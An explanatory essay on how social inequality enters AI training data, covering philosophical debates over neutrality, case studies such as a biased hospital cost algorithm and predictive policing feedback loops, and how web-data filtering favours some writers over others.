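# Social Inequality in Training Data and Whether AI Can Have a Neutral View

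## What does it mean to say that no training data are neutral?

Artificial intelligence systems learn from training data, which are records that people made, such as web pages, books, photographs, medical files and court records. The societies that produced these records treated people unequally by sex, race, class and much else. The records reflect that treatment, and a system that learns from them can learn the inequality too. Much of the research on this problem treats it as a defect to repair. A rival view, which grew out of feminist philosophy of science and later entered machine learning, holds that no series of repairs can produce a neutral system, because people make each repair from their own viewpoint.

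### How a model learns from data

For most of the history of computing, programmers wrote the rules that a program followed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers now build chatbots and image generators by deep learning, in which a network of simple processing units learns a task from examples. Engineers call the strengths of the connections between these units weights. When the network makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little so that the network does better next time. A language model, for instance, typically learns by predicting the next word in a stretch of text, with the actual next word as the right answer. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights summarize which things go together in the data.

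The training procedure treats word associations the same way, whatever their cause. "Paris" appears near "France" because of geography, while "nurse" appears near "she" because most nurses have been women and because of how people write about nurses. Distinguishing a useful fact from a stereotype takes a judgement that is not part of the procedure.

To train a large model, developers first collect and clean the raw material. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The result is a "base model" with broad information but no particular job. Post-training then pushes that model towards the behaviour the developer wants. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may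 depend on which answers people prefer or, as in mathematics or programming, on a check for correctness.

People make decisions at all of these stages, including the routine ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that development teams filter their data to reduce harmful content and to improve representation across topics and sources. Someone has to decide what counts as harmful and how much of each topic the data should include.

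### Two meanings of "bias"

Statisticians and social critics both talk about bias, and they mean different things. In statistics, bias is the gap between what a method estimates on average and the true value. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, then

bias = E[θ̂] − θ

where E stands for the average over many repetitions. Bathroom scales that read two kilos heavy have a bias of two kilos, and they wrong nobody. The social sense of the word concerns unfairness: a system is biased if it treats some groups worse than others in a way that people have good reason to object to.

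A system can have either kind of bias without the other. The scales have only the statistical kind. A model that estimates from historical records how likely a surgeon is to be a man has no statistical bias if it gets the share exactly right. But a hospital that used the estimate to rank applicants for a surgical post would still treat women unfairly, and the estimate's accuracy would not justify that treatment.

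Statistical bias is measured against the true value, while social bias is measured against some idea of how people ought to fare. Most of the trouble over neutral data arises because measurement can't establish how people ought to fare.

### The view from nowhere

Philosophers have long hoped for a standard that belongs to no one in particular. Its best-known modern name comes from *The View from Nowhere* (1986), by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. He had worked out much of the idea some years earlier in his Oxford lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel, 1979), which describe objectivity as a method of understanding. A person can repeatedly step back from their view of something and form a new view that includes the old one, and the person who held it, among the things to explain.

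The method has worked best in physics, where Nagel divides it into three steps. People first notice that things cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies. They then notice that the same things also act on other objects and would exist even if nobody perceived them, so their real nature need not resemble how they look or feel. Finally, people try to describe that nature without reference to any perceiver. For example, a thermometer reads the same for two people even if one finds the room warm and the other finds it chilly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists the attractions of such a description: it would settle disputes between observers, explain why each of them sees what they see, and provide a basis for prediction and control.

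Nagel never thought the method could capture everything. Someone might have a very complete objective account of a cockroach's sense of taste, he says, and still not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to the cockroach. Points of view are part of the world, and an objective description leaves something of them out, so it is false if presented as complete. He also expects that some ethical values cannot be understood neutrally at all. But he does not draw a sceptical conclusion. He thinks giving up on objective understanding because it cannot be complete would be like giving up axioms in mathematics for the same reason.

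The phrase "view from nowhere" is often used to label a naive belief in pure objectivity, but it comes from someone who held a more careful position: people can only partly reach this ideal, but it is worth trying to get closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more pessimistic, rating science's prospects of such a view as "fairly slim". One reason is that evidence alone seldom settles which theory to accept, and many philosophers think that scientists use value judgements to close the gap. The philosopher John Norton argues instead that facts about the subject matter justify the inference from evidence to theory, without any need for values. The encyclopedia considers this view too optimistic. Even if Norton is right, his argument concerns what people may conclude from evidence, not what a model should do with a true but unhappy fact, such as a shortage of women among surgeons.

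### Haraway and the god trick

Two years after Nagel's book, the feminist theorist and historian of science Donna Haraway published an essay that reads naturally as a reply to him, although she never mentions him and began it as a commentary on a book by the philosopher Sandra Harding. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) criticizes what she calls the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere.

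One of Haraway's examples is the pictures of the outer planets in an anniversary volume of the National Geographic Society. People had made them by reassembling digital signals from space probes into images and enhancing the colour, but the volume invited readers to experience them as direct sight. Haraway objects that this presentation makes the machinery seem transparent, which leaves viewers with nothing to ask about, though she does not call the pictures fakes. She thinks the problem extends to unaided eyes. A dog has few retinal cells for colour and much neural tissue for smell, an insect has compound eyes, and each animal's senses organise the world in a particular and partial way.

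Haraway uses the term "situated knowledge" for the general thesis that all knowledge comes from a particular social and bodily position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of a lock, which a thief sees as a frustrating obstacle and its owner sees as security. Neither has to be wrong about the lock. Their situations affect what they notice and why it matters to them, and the entry puts off the question of whose claims are true.

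Haraway rejects relativism, the view that every position is as good as every other, as firmly as she rejects the god trick. She regards it as a second version of the same trick, because a relativist who grants equal standing to all positions also speaks from no position and so is accountable for nothing. She had seen feminists, herself included, set out to show that hostile scientific claims were products of their time, using arguments so strong that feminists could no longer say anything reliable about the world themselves. She wanted to recognize the history behind every claim and still be committed to faithful accounts of a real world.

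Haraway's solution is to redefine objectivity as partial and answerable vision. People who say where they are looking from, and through what instruments, give others something to question. She calls claims to see from nowhere irresponsible, in the literal sense that nobody can call the speaker to account. She also prefers the viewpoints of people low in the social order, who she thinks are less likely to be fooled by such claims, but she warns against romanticising them and insists that their claims need criticism too. The essay explains why people should disclose their positions better than it explains how to rank those positions, since the only test it offers is critical conversation between partial views.

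### From knowers to models

In *Disembodied Machine Learning*, Waseem, Lulz and colleagues (2021) applied Haraway's argument to natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They find the god trick in the designer, the data and the model. Designers develop methods and apply them to other people's words. The data are separated from the context in which they were written, and often carry labels from workers who may not know what the labels are for. The model can draw only on the positions present in its data. Waseem and colleagues consider two popular remedies insufficient. A more diverse team may spot discriminatory results sooner, but it will not necessarily examine its own viewpoint. Collecting more data does not settle whose language the data represent, or how.

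Their clearest case is translation. The English word "doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, but German normally requires a choice between *Arzt*, a male doctor, and *Ärztin*, a female one. In what the 2021 paper called a classic example, "doctor" was translated as *Arzt* and "nurse" as *Krankenschwester*, the feminine form. Either translation may be right in one context and wrong in another. Yet most methods for training and scoring translation systems assume that each text has a single correct answer, so a default replaces the missing context. In this example, the default gives the more prestigious job to the man.

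Suppose that 80 per cent of nurses are women and that the sentence gives no clue to the nurse's gender. A system that always picks the feminine form will be wrong 20 per cent of the time. One that picks it at random in 80 per cent of cases, to mirror the workforce, will be wrong 32 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), and one that picks between the forms by coin toss will be wrong half the time. Of these three policies, the most stereotyped is also the most accurate, so a developer who scores systems by accuracy alone will end up with it as the default. Choosing either of the others means deciding that something else matters more, such as resemblance to the present workforce or equal visibility for men and women. The developer could avoid guessing by printing both forms, but that also rests on a view, that fewer assumptions about gender are worth some clutter for readers.

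Waseem and colleagues extend the point to tasks that look purely technical. Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and the usual set of labels for English comes from a collection called the Penn Treebank. Those labels reflect a linguistic theory based on particular kinds of English, so they fit slang and other varieties less well. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figure for how much the mismatch reduces accuracy, and its argument rests on examples and other people's studies, with no experiment of its own.

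### The argument in steps

Neither Haraway nor Waseem and colleagues lay their reasoning out as a numbered argument, and a defender might want to reword parts of it, but it comes to roughly this:

1. People make data about people in unequal societies, and the data reflect the inequality.
2. To remove an inequality from the data, someone needs a standard for what the data would look like without it.
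3. Someone chooses that standard, and chooses it from some social position.
4. Debiasing (changing data, a model or its outputs to reduce a measured bias) therefore replaces one position with another. It does not arrive at no position.
5. Whoever does the debiasing should therefore state the position and leave it open to challenge.

The premise about unequal societies is the easiest to support. *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, a chapter of the book *Data Feminism*, compares two maps of Detroit. Businessmen on the city's Board of Commerce and officials of a federal home loan board, nearly all of them white men, published the first in 1939 to grade neighbourhoods by lending risk. Every Black neighbourhood fell into the red, high-risk areas. A group of young Black residents and white academic geographers, led by the organiser Gwendolyn Warren, produced the second in 1971 to show where commuters'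 cars had killed Black children, six of them at a single corner within six months. Nobody kept detailed records of those deaths, and Warren had to use political contacts to get the details from the police. Both groups used ordinary mapping techniques, but they differed over what was worth mapping, and only the first had institutions collecting the facts it wanted. The chapter says that data are always the product of unequal social relations. That seems too strong for some data, such as tide tables, but the argument depends only on data about people.

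A developer who leaves the data alone is still applying a standard, because they have accepted the existing pattern as good enough to copy. The AI company Anthropic acknowledges something similar about the personality of its model Claude, writing that once a developer has decided to create a model, "even inaction is a kind of action".

The argument is weakest where it moves from who chose a standard to what the standard is worth. French scientists chose the metre in the 1790s from a very particular position, but that position does not bias measurements in metres, which anyone can convert into feet without loss. If standards of fairness could be converted into one another like that, the position of whoever chose them would be of only historical interest. The translation example suggests that they cannot, since a system that mirrors the workforce and a system that shows men and women equally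 often will give different outputs, and no formula turns one policy into the other. The argument therefore holds where rival standards lead to different results and people disagree about which results they want. It does not follow that the rivals are equally good, and Haraway would object to that claim.

The closing recommendation also needs another premise, because facts about how people choose standards don't establish what anyone should do. Haraway supplies the premise that those who have to live with a claim are entitled to ask who is making it, when she describes claims to rational knowledge as "claims on people's lives". Harding similarly demands "strong objectivity", which requires inquirers to examine their own position as part of the inquiry. Some researchers now try to describe the position, or "positionality", of a model as well as that of its makers.

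### Three claims of different strength

People who say that training data are never neutral may mean any of these:

- Data carry inequality.
- Nobody can fully remove the inequality.
- No neutral end point exists.

The claim that data carry inequality is empirical, and researchers can check it one dataset at a time. Someone can accept it and still expect engineers to fix the problem completely. The claim that nobody can fully remove the inequality is about the limits of methods, and a better method could refute it, at least for a particular measure in a particular model. The claim that there is no neutral end point is conceptual. Reducing the measured gap between two groups to zero would not refute it, because a critic could still ask who picked the measure and why zero was the target.

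Whether bias can be fully removed from training data is a separate question from whether there is a neutral description to aim for. A follower of Nagel could say that a neutral description is a real ideal that nobody will ever fully reach, but that every correction can still bring a model nearer to it. The sensible response would then be to keep improving the corrections. Someone who thinks no such ideal exists may value the same corrections, but will want the people who make them to explain whose idea of fairness they used, and will want others to have a say in it.

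Waseem and colleagues don't keep the difficulty of removing bias separate from the question of whether bias-free machine learning is a sensible goal. In their summary, they describe mitigating bias as "near-impossible" and say that debiasing corrects only a fraction of biases. In their discussion, they call the quest for bias-free machine learning redundant. These positions are in tension, because a fraction implies a total, and they criticise other researchers for treating bias as a finite quantity that can be isolated and minimised.

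## How does social inequality get into the records that models learn from?

Inequality can enter training data through accurate records of an unjust world or through records that are wrong about the world. Under certain conditions, discrimination in the records can even bias a model in favour of the people who suffered it. These differences matter to anyone trying to repair the data, because better measurement can correct a distorted record but can't fix an accurate record of injustice, which contains no error.

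### Accurate records of unequal treatment

In 2023, American women who worked full time all year earned about 83 cents for every dollar that men earned. A model that learns to suggest salaries from these workers' pay records will tend to suggest lower ones for women. Researchers use the term "historical bias" for inequality that appears in data because the data accurately record an unequal world.

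With pay figures, people can dispute whether the men and women did comparable work. Medical spending is a clearer case, because researchers can compare the care patients received with how ill they were. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis.

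All of these patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and child care, and to mistrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Whatever the mix of causes, insurers' records measure cost well, so the $1,801 gap reflects a real difference in American medical spending.

### Cost in place of illness

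The harm came from how a software company used such facts. Hospitals run "care management" programmes, which give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, these tools scored about 200 million Americans a year. The company wanted to predict who would need the most care, but insurance data don't record need. It therefore trained the algorithm to predict next year's cost as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

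Patients whose scores put them in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at that cut-off had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. They then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

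The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted cost well, as it was trained to do, with little racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the scores were badly biased as predictions of illness, which an auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have missed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the failure as a mismatch between target and proxy, which arises before the model is trained.

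Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of label (the answer a model learns to give) mattered by training new models on the same patients. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined cost and illness, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure without changing any patient's record.

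### People missing from the data

A dataset can also describe everyone in it correctly but leave many people out. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) classified people by skin tone in two photo collections that researchers used to test face-analysis software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other.

An unbalanced test hides failures on the groups it under-represents. Suppose a program gets 1 per cent of lighter-skinned faces wrong and 30 per cent of darker-skinned ones. On the collection that is 86.2 per cent lighter-skinned, its overall error is about 5 per cent (0.862 × 1 + 0.138 × 30), and its maker can advertise 95 per cent accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru found a similar gap in three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded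 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The companies had not published their training data, so the study gave stronger evidence of the gap than of its cause.

When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products in 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. A gap like this seems to close quickly once someone measures it publicly and the company can collect more images of faces.

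A company can photograph more faces, but other gaps in the data are harder to fill. Much of the text that language models learn from comes from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose contributors have been mostly men. Crime records leave out people who don't call the police, and a company can't easily collect reports that nobody made. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime across Bogotá, then deleted some of the crimes to match how often victims in each district report them. Forecasting models trained on the remaining crimes predicted fewer hotspots in the districts where people report less, whatever the real level of crime.

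### Past decisions as labels

In hiring, the obvious label is whether the company hired the applicant. A model trained on that label will imitate the people who made those decisions, including their prejudices. The standard example is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned. According to press reports in 2018, it was trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and marked down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers could remove the effect of particular words, but they could not be sure that the tool would not rely on substitutes. The case illustrates how the problem works, but its size is unknown because Amazon published no measurements.

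Gebru (2019), in *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender*, warns that such tools also make later training data worse, because the people they select become examples for the next version. For Amazon's tool, this is a prediction about what would have happened if it had been used more widely.

Amazon's hiring records may well have been free of errors. They were good evidence of what recruiters had done but poor evidence of who could do the job, much as the hospital's reliable records of spending were poor evidence of illness.

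### A distorted record: women's ages online

To show that a record is distorted, and not just unwelcome, researchers need an independent measure of the truth, which doesn't exist for most stereotypes. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied age in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* because official statistics record it. The US census shows no systematic difference in age between working women and working men. Occupations with more women also haven't had younger or older workers over the past decade.

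A study of nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube found that women looked younger than men in every collection, including several that engineers use to train image software. The largest collection came from Google searches for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". Three paid workers judged the age and gender of each face in it.

The age gap also appeared among celebrities, for whom the researchers could use real birth dates instead of workers' estimates. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. Workers misjudging women's ages can't explain this gap, but it is weak evidence of distortion because the pictures may accurately record whom the entertainment industry prefers to make famous.

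The comparison with the census is a better test. Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their categories to census occupations. In every census year they examined, women in sales, production and service work were older than men, but in Google Images the men were older. The match is coarse because the census gives age and gender together only for whole industries, so part of the difference could come from which jobs within an industry people photograph. Even so, accurate reporting can't easily explain a reversal of the true order.

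The pattern also appears in language models. In GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age. The correlation was 0.87, out of a maximum of 1. Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

The distortion also affects what people believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google Images for pictures of people in various occupations and uploaded one for each, while a control group searched for things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then estimated the average age of people in particular occupations. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower than the control group, and those who had uploaded a man guessed 0.64 years higher. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random but chose their own pictures, so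 their existing beliefs may account for some of this difference.

Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini, in June 2024) write 34,560 résumés for fictional applicants in 54 occupations. The prompts differed only in the occupation and the applicant's name, and the researchers had matched the male and female names for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with 0.9 years less experience. When the researchers asked it to score the résumés out of 100, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women. The extra benefit for men was small, about 0.04 points per year of age. That adds up to a little over one point across thirty years, which could decide who gets an interview in a close ranking. Young women, though, scored higher than young men.

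Both of the named models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. No one outside the companies knows which training text produced the gap because, according to Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, the companies keep their methods secret. The direction of the error is still informative, because it doesn't match the American workforce. A model that portrays most surgeons as men is at least repeating a fact, but a developer who cared only about accuracy would want to fix one that portrays working women as younger than working men.

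### Records that produce more records

Some datasets grow as a result of the decisions people base on them. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will occur. Police then patrol those places, find crimes there and add them to the records.

In 2016, the statistician Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from public health surveys. Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, explains that the surveys suggested drug use was spread widely across the city, while the records placed most drug crime in a few poorer neighbourhoods with many minority residents. A forecasting algorithm trained on the records would have sent police almost exclusively to those neighbourhoods.

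Lum and Isaac used the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product, and not the company's actual forecasts, as the news outlet The Markup (2021) points out. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. It estimates the rate of crime in a district at time *t* as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the district's background rate, each tᵢ is the time of a past recorded incident, θ sets how many further crimes an incident triggers, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. Race appears nowhere in the formula, and the company has cited this as a protection for civil rights. But the sum runs over recorded incidents, and officers record more of them where they spend more time.

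A small example shows how such a loop works. Two districts, A and B, have exactly the same amount of crime. Police used to patrol A more, so the records contain 60 crimes from A and 40 from B. Each day the department sends one patrol to a district picked at random, with odds that match the records, and a crime enters the records only if the patrol finds it. Let p be the chance that a day's patrol finds a crime, which is the same in both places. The chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is then

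0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4p) = 0.6

So the new records repeat the old proportions, and A's expected share stays at 60 per cent for as long as the department runs the system. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process as an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and, if the patrol found a crime, adds another of the same colour. Luck in the early draws moves the share a little in any single run, so from a start of 60 and 40 it usually settles between 50 and 70 per cent. Even after a million patrols, the share has no tendency to move towards the correct figure of 50 per cent.

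The outcome is worse if the department always patrols the district with the higher count, because officers never return to B. After 100 more recorded crimes, A has 160 of the 200 on file, or 80 per cent. After 900 more it has 96 per cent, and its share keeps rising towards 100.

Patrols assigned at random, weighted by recorded crime, can also become concentrated in one district if true crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 per cent chance in the other, the second district eventually receives all the patrols, although it has only about 52 per cent of the crime. In a simulation with figures from the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, the district with more incidents should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols but ended up with all of them. Giving crimes reported by residents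 the same weight as those found by patrols reduced the error but didn't remove it.

Their remedy is to discard some of the records. If police spend 60 per cent of their days in A, the department discards 60 per cent of the crimes they find there and 40 per cent of those they find in B. In the example, the department then adds records from A at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 and from B at 0.4 × 0.6. These rates are equal, so the shares drift to 50 per cent. The method works only if patrols find crime at its true rate wherever they go. It would fail if officers treated the same behaviour as a crime in one district and ignored it in the other.

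Field evidence is more reassuring than the simulations, though it addresses a narrower question. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Officers received patrol maps from an algorithm on some days and from a human analyst on others, without knowing which. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. However, two of the three researchers had helped develop the algorithm, and the trial could not detect any bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared. The trial also used burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report, whereas Lum and Isaac used drug crimes, which police mostly discover themselves. Brantingham and colleagues say their result may not hold for software that learns from arrests or from offences where officers have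 more discretion.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops both in predictive software and in the older practice of patrolling known hot spots. The software was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. Contrary to the usual expectation, some of the systems drifted towards sending more officers to white neighbourhoods when the simulation started with all crime records from 2018 and 2019.

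Language models face a similar risk, since their output ends up on the web, where developers collect more training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output, rare material disappears first. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models degrade much less if developers keep the original human text and add the model-written text to it. Neither experiment was about social groups, but minority dialects and unusual careers are rare in most collections of text, so they would be among the first to disappear.

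### Is it always "bias in, bias out"?

Cases like these have made a slogan of "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, show that it can fail, and even give the opposite of the truth. In their main example, police officers decide which pedestrians to search for contraband, and a model learns from the results. An officer searches someone if

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left side is the officer's estimate of the chance that the person is carrying contraband (Y). It depends on what the officer records, such as time and place (X), what the officer sees but doesn't record, such as nervous behaviour (U), and race (R, 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones). The burden of a search sets the threshold c, and τ measures how far prejudice lowers that threshold for Black pedestrians.

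Some invented numbers make the result easier to follow. Suppose that half of each racial group looks nervous and half looks calm. Nervous people carry contraband 25 per cent of the time and calm people 5 per cent, so the true rate in both groups is 15 per cent. Officers search white pedestrians when the risk is at least 20 per cent, which means only the nervous ones. Prejudice lowers the threshold for Black pedestrians to 5 per cent, so officers search all of them. The model never sees who looked nervous. What it learns depends on what its developer asks it to predict:

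| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, learned only from people whom officers searched | 25% | 15% |
| Whether an officer would search the person | 50% | 100% |
| A search that finds contraband, with "no" for everyone unsearched | 12.5% | 15% |

When officers are prejudiced against Black pedestrians, they search only the most suspicious white pedestrians, so a model trained only on completed searches rates white pedestrians as the greater risk. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and prove that it grows with the officers' prejudice. A model trained to predict the officers' own decisions reproduces the prejudice instead, as does one that counts unsearched people as innocent. Rambachan and Roth found the same patterns when they artificially varied the degree of bias in records of more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk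 programme between 2008 and 2013.

Hiring works in the same way. If prejudiced managers hire Black applicants only when they are outstanding, the company's Black employees will perform unusually well, and a model that learns to predict performance from their records will favour Black applicants. A model trained instead to predict whom the managers would hire will copy their prejudice. Whether a hiring tool will discriminate therefore depends on what its developers trained it to predict, as well as on how prejudiced the company used to be.

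The patrol example goes wrong for the same reason. By counting only recorded crimes, the department treats every unpatrolled street as a street without crime, which is the mistake in the last row of the table. If it divided the crimes it found by the number of patrols it sent, A and B would soon look alike.

Bias reversal does not guarantee fairness. In the pedestrian example, the model is still wrong about white people, and its estimate for Black people is right only because officers searched so many who were carrying nothing. The proof also assumes that the recorded outcome is accurate. If officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or overlook it on white ones, the reversal can disappear. For a related reason, the result does not apply to the hospital algorithm. Its developers had a cost for every patient, but cost understated how ill the Black patients were.

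## What do filtering, labelling and rating add to the data?

Before training a language model on web pages, developers use software to check whether each page is in the right language, well written and free of offensive words. After pretraining, people and other models rate the new model's output. Developers take these steps to improve the result, and each step applies a standard that somebody chose. Suppose a nurse in Lagos runs a website with advice about contraception, mostly in English but with some paragraphs in Yoruba. Filtering could remove her page at several points.

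### Crawling and language detection

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a dataset Google researchers made by filtering the April 2019 snapshot. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3 per cent were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, about three were hosted in Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites are hosted abroad, so the gap in authorship is probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

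A program then estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the developer picks the cut-off. For C4, it was 99 per cent. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that this step removed about half of the pages, and that 24 per cent of the remainder were then discarded for poor quality.

Most of the discarded half was presumably in other languages, but language detectors also reject some English. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) matched 10.3 million websites with their creators' self-descriptions and ran ten common filters over them. All the pages had already passed a loose check for English. When the researchers removed the pages that one popular detector scored lowest, they cut those associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as those associated with Northern Europe. Detectors sometimes mistook the names of products, people and places for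 foreign words. Many pages were also bilingual, and a detector gives the whole document one score, so the nurse's Yoruba paragraphs would count against her English ones. Asian pages still had the lowest language scores after the researchers allowed for topic and length. National wealth doesn't seem to explain this, since they found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

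### How a quality filter works

Much of the web is spam, menus and privacy policies, and no team can read billions of pages. Developers therefore pick some text that they consider good and train a small program to find more like it. The best-studied example is the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its language model of 2020. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They gave a classifier 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, and another 240 million from random Common Crawl pages. The classifier then scores a new page as

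P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + Σ wⱼxⱼ)))

where xⱼ measures how much the page uses a particular word or short phrase, wⱼ is the weight that the classifier learned for it, and b is a constant. Phrases that are commoner in the chosen texts get positive weights. At no point does anyone define good writing. The program learns only which of two piles a page resembles, and the second pile isn't even bad writing, just whatever was on the web.

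Other developers use perplexity, which measures how badly a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | preceding words))

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A low score means the page reads like Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between this method's scores for different topics and those of a classifier that also learned from Wikipedia, so the developer's choice of method matters as well as the choice of reference text.

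Both methods favour text written in the same register as the reference text. Encyclopedias and news reports seldom use "I" or "you", while a nurse giving advice often uses both. Among student opinion articles, Gururangan and colleagues found that first- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by about 5 percentage points. Articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food.

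The articles came from American high school newspapers, which the researchers chose because they could link each school to census data. Across 968 schools, the filter gave higher scores to larger schools and to those in richer, more urban and more educated places. Each effect was small on its own. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a score one percentage point higher, as was a 14-point rise in the urban share of the population. But the study's regression predicts a score about 11 points higher for a school in a wholly urban county than for one in a wholly rural county, if the urban county also has house prices four times as high and 40 percentage points more graduates. The regression explains only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, though, and it doesn't control for what the students wrote about.

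Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the filter favours students at well-funded schools because they write better. They compared its scores with other judgements of quality and found little agreement. Reliable and unreliable news sites got similar scores. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the candidate had answered. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The filter measures similarity to its reference text, which is useful for removing spam but poorly suited to ranking poems.

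Filters don't always favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues found that filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations did score lower, but the relationship was weak.

Developers now often use a language model to set the standard for filtering. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes how this was done for FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset. Its developers had Meta's Llama 3 score sample pages for educational value, trained a smaller classifier on those scores, and used a cut-off to reduce about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1.3 trillion. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) checked the scores by giving people the same instructions as the model. On average, people scored pages 0.77 points lower than the model did, on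 a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after being rewritten in Wikipedia's style, so the typical gap may be smaller.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that classifier filters work because they discard poor text, not because the pages they keep resemble the reference set. If so, developers might be able to remove junk without favouring one register by ranking everything else on its likeness to an encyclopedia. Other teams are adapting English filters to more languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) concludes that this adds no regional or cultural bias in itself, "provided the base English classifier and embedding models are unbiased", which is a large assumption.

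### The C4 word list

C4's makers also deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. People first compiled the list to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where wrongly blocking a word does very little harm. The list includes "sex", so the filter would probably delete the nurse's page.

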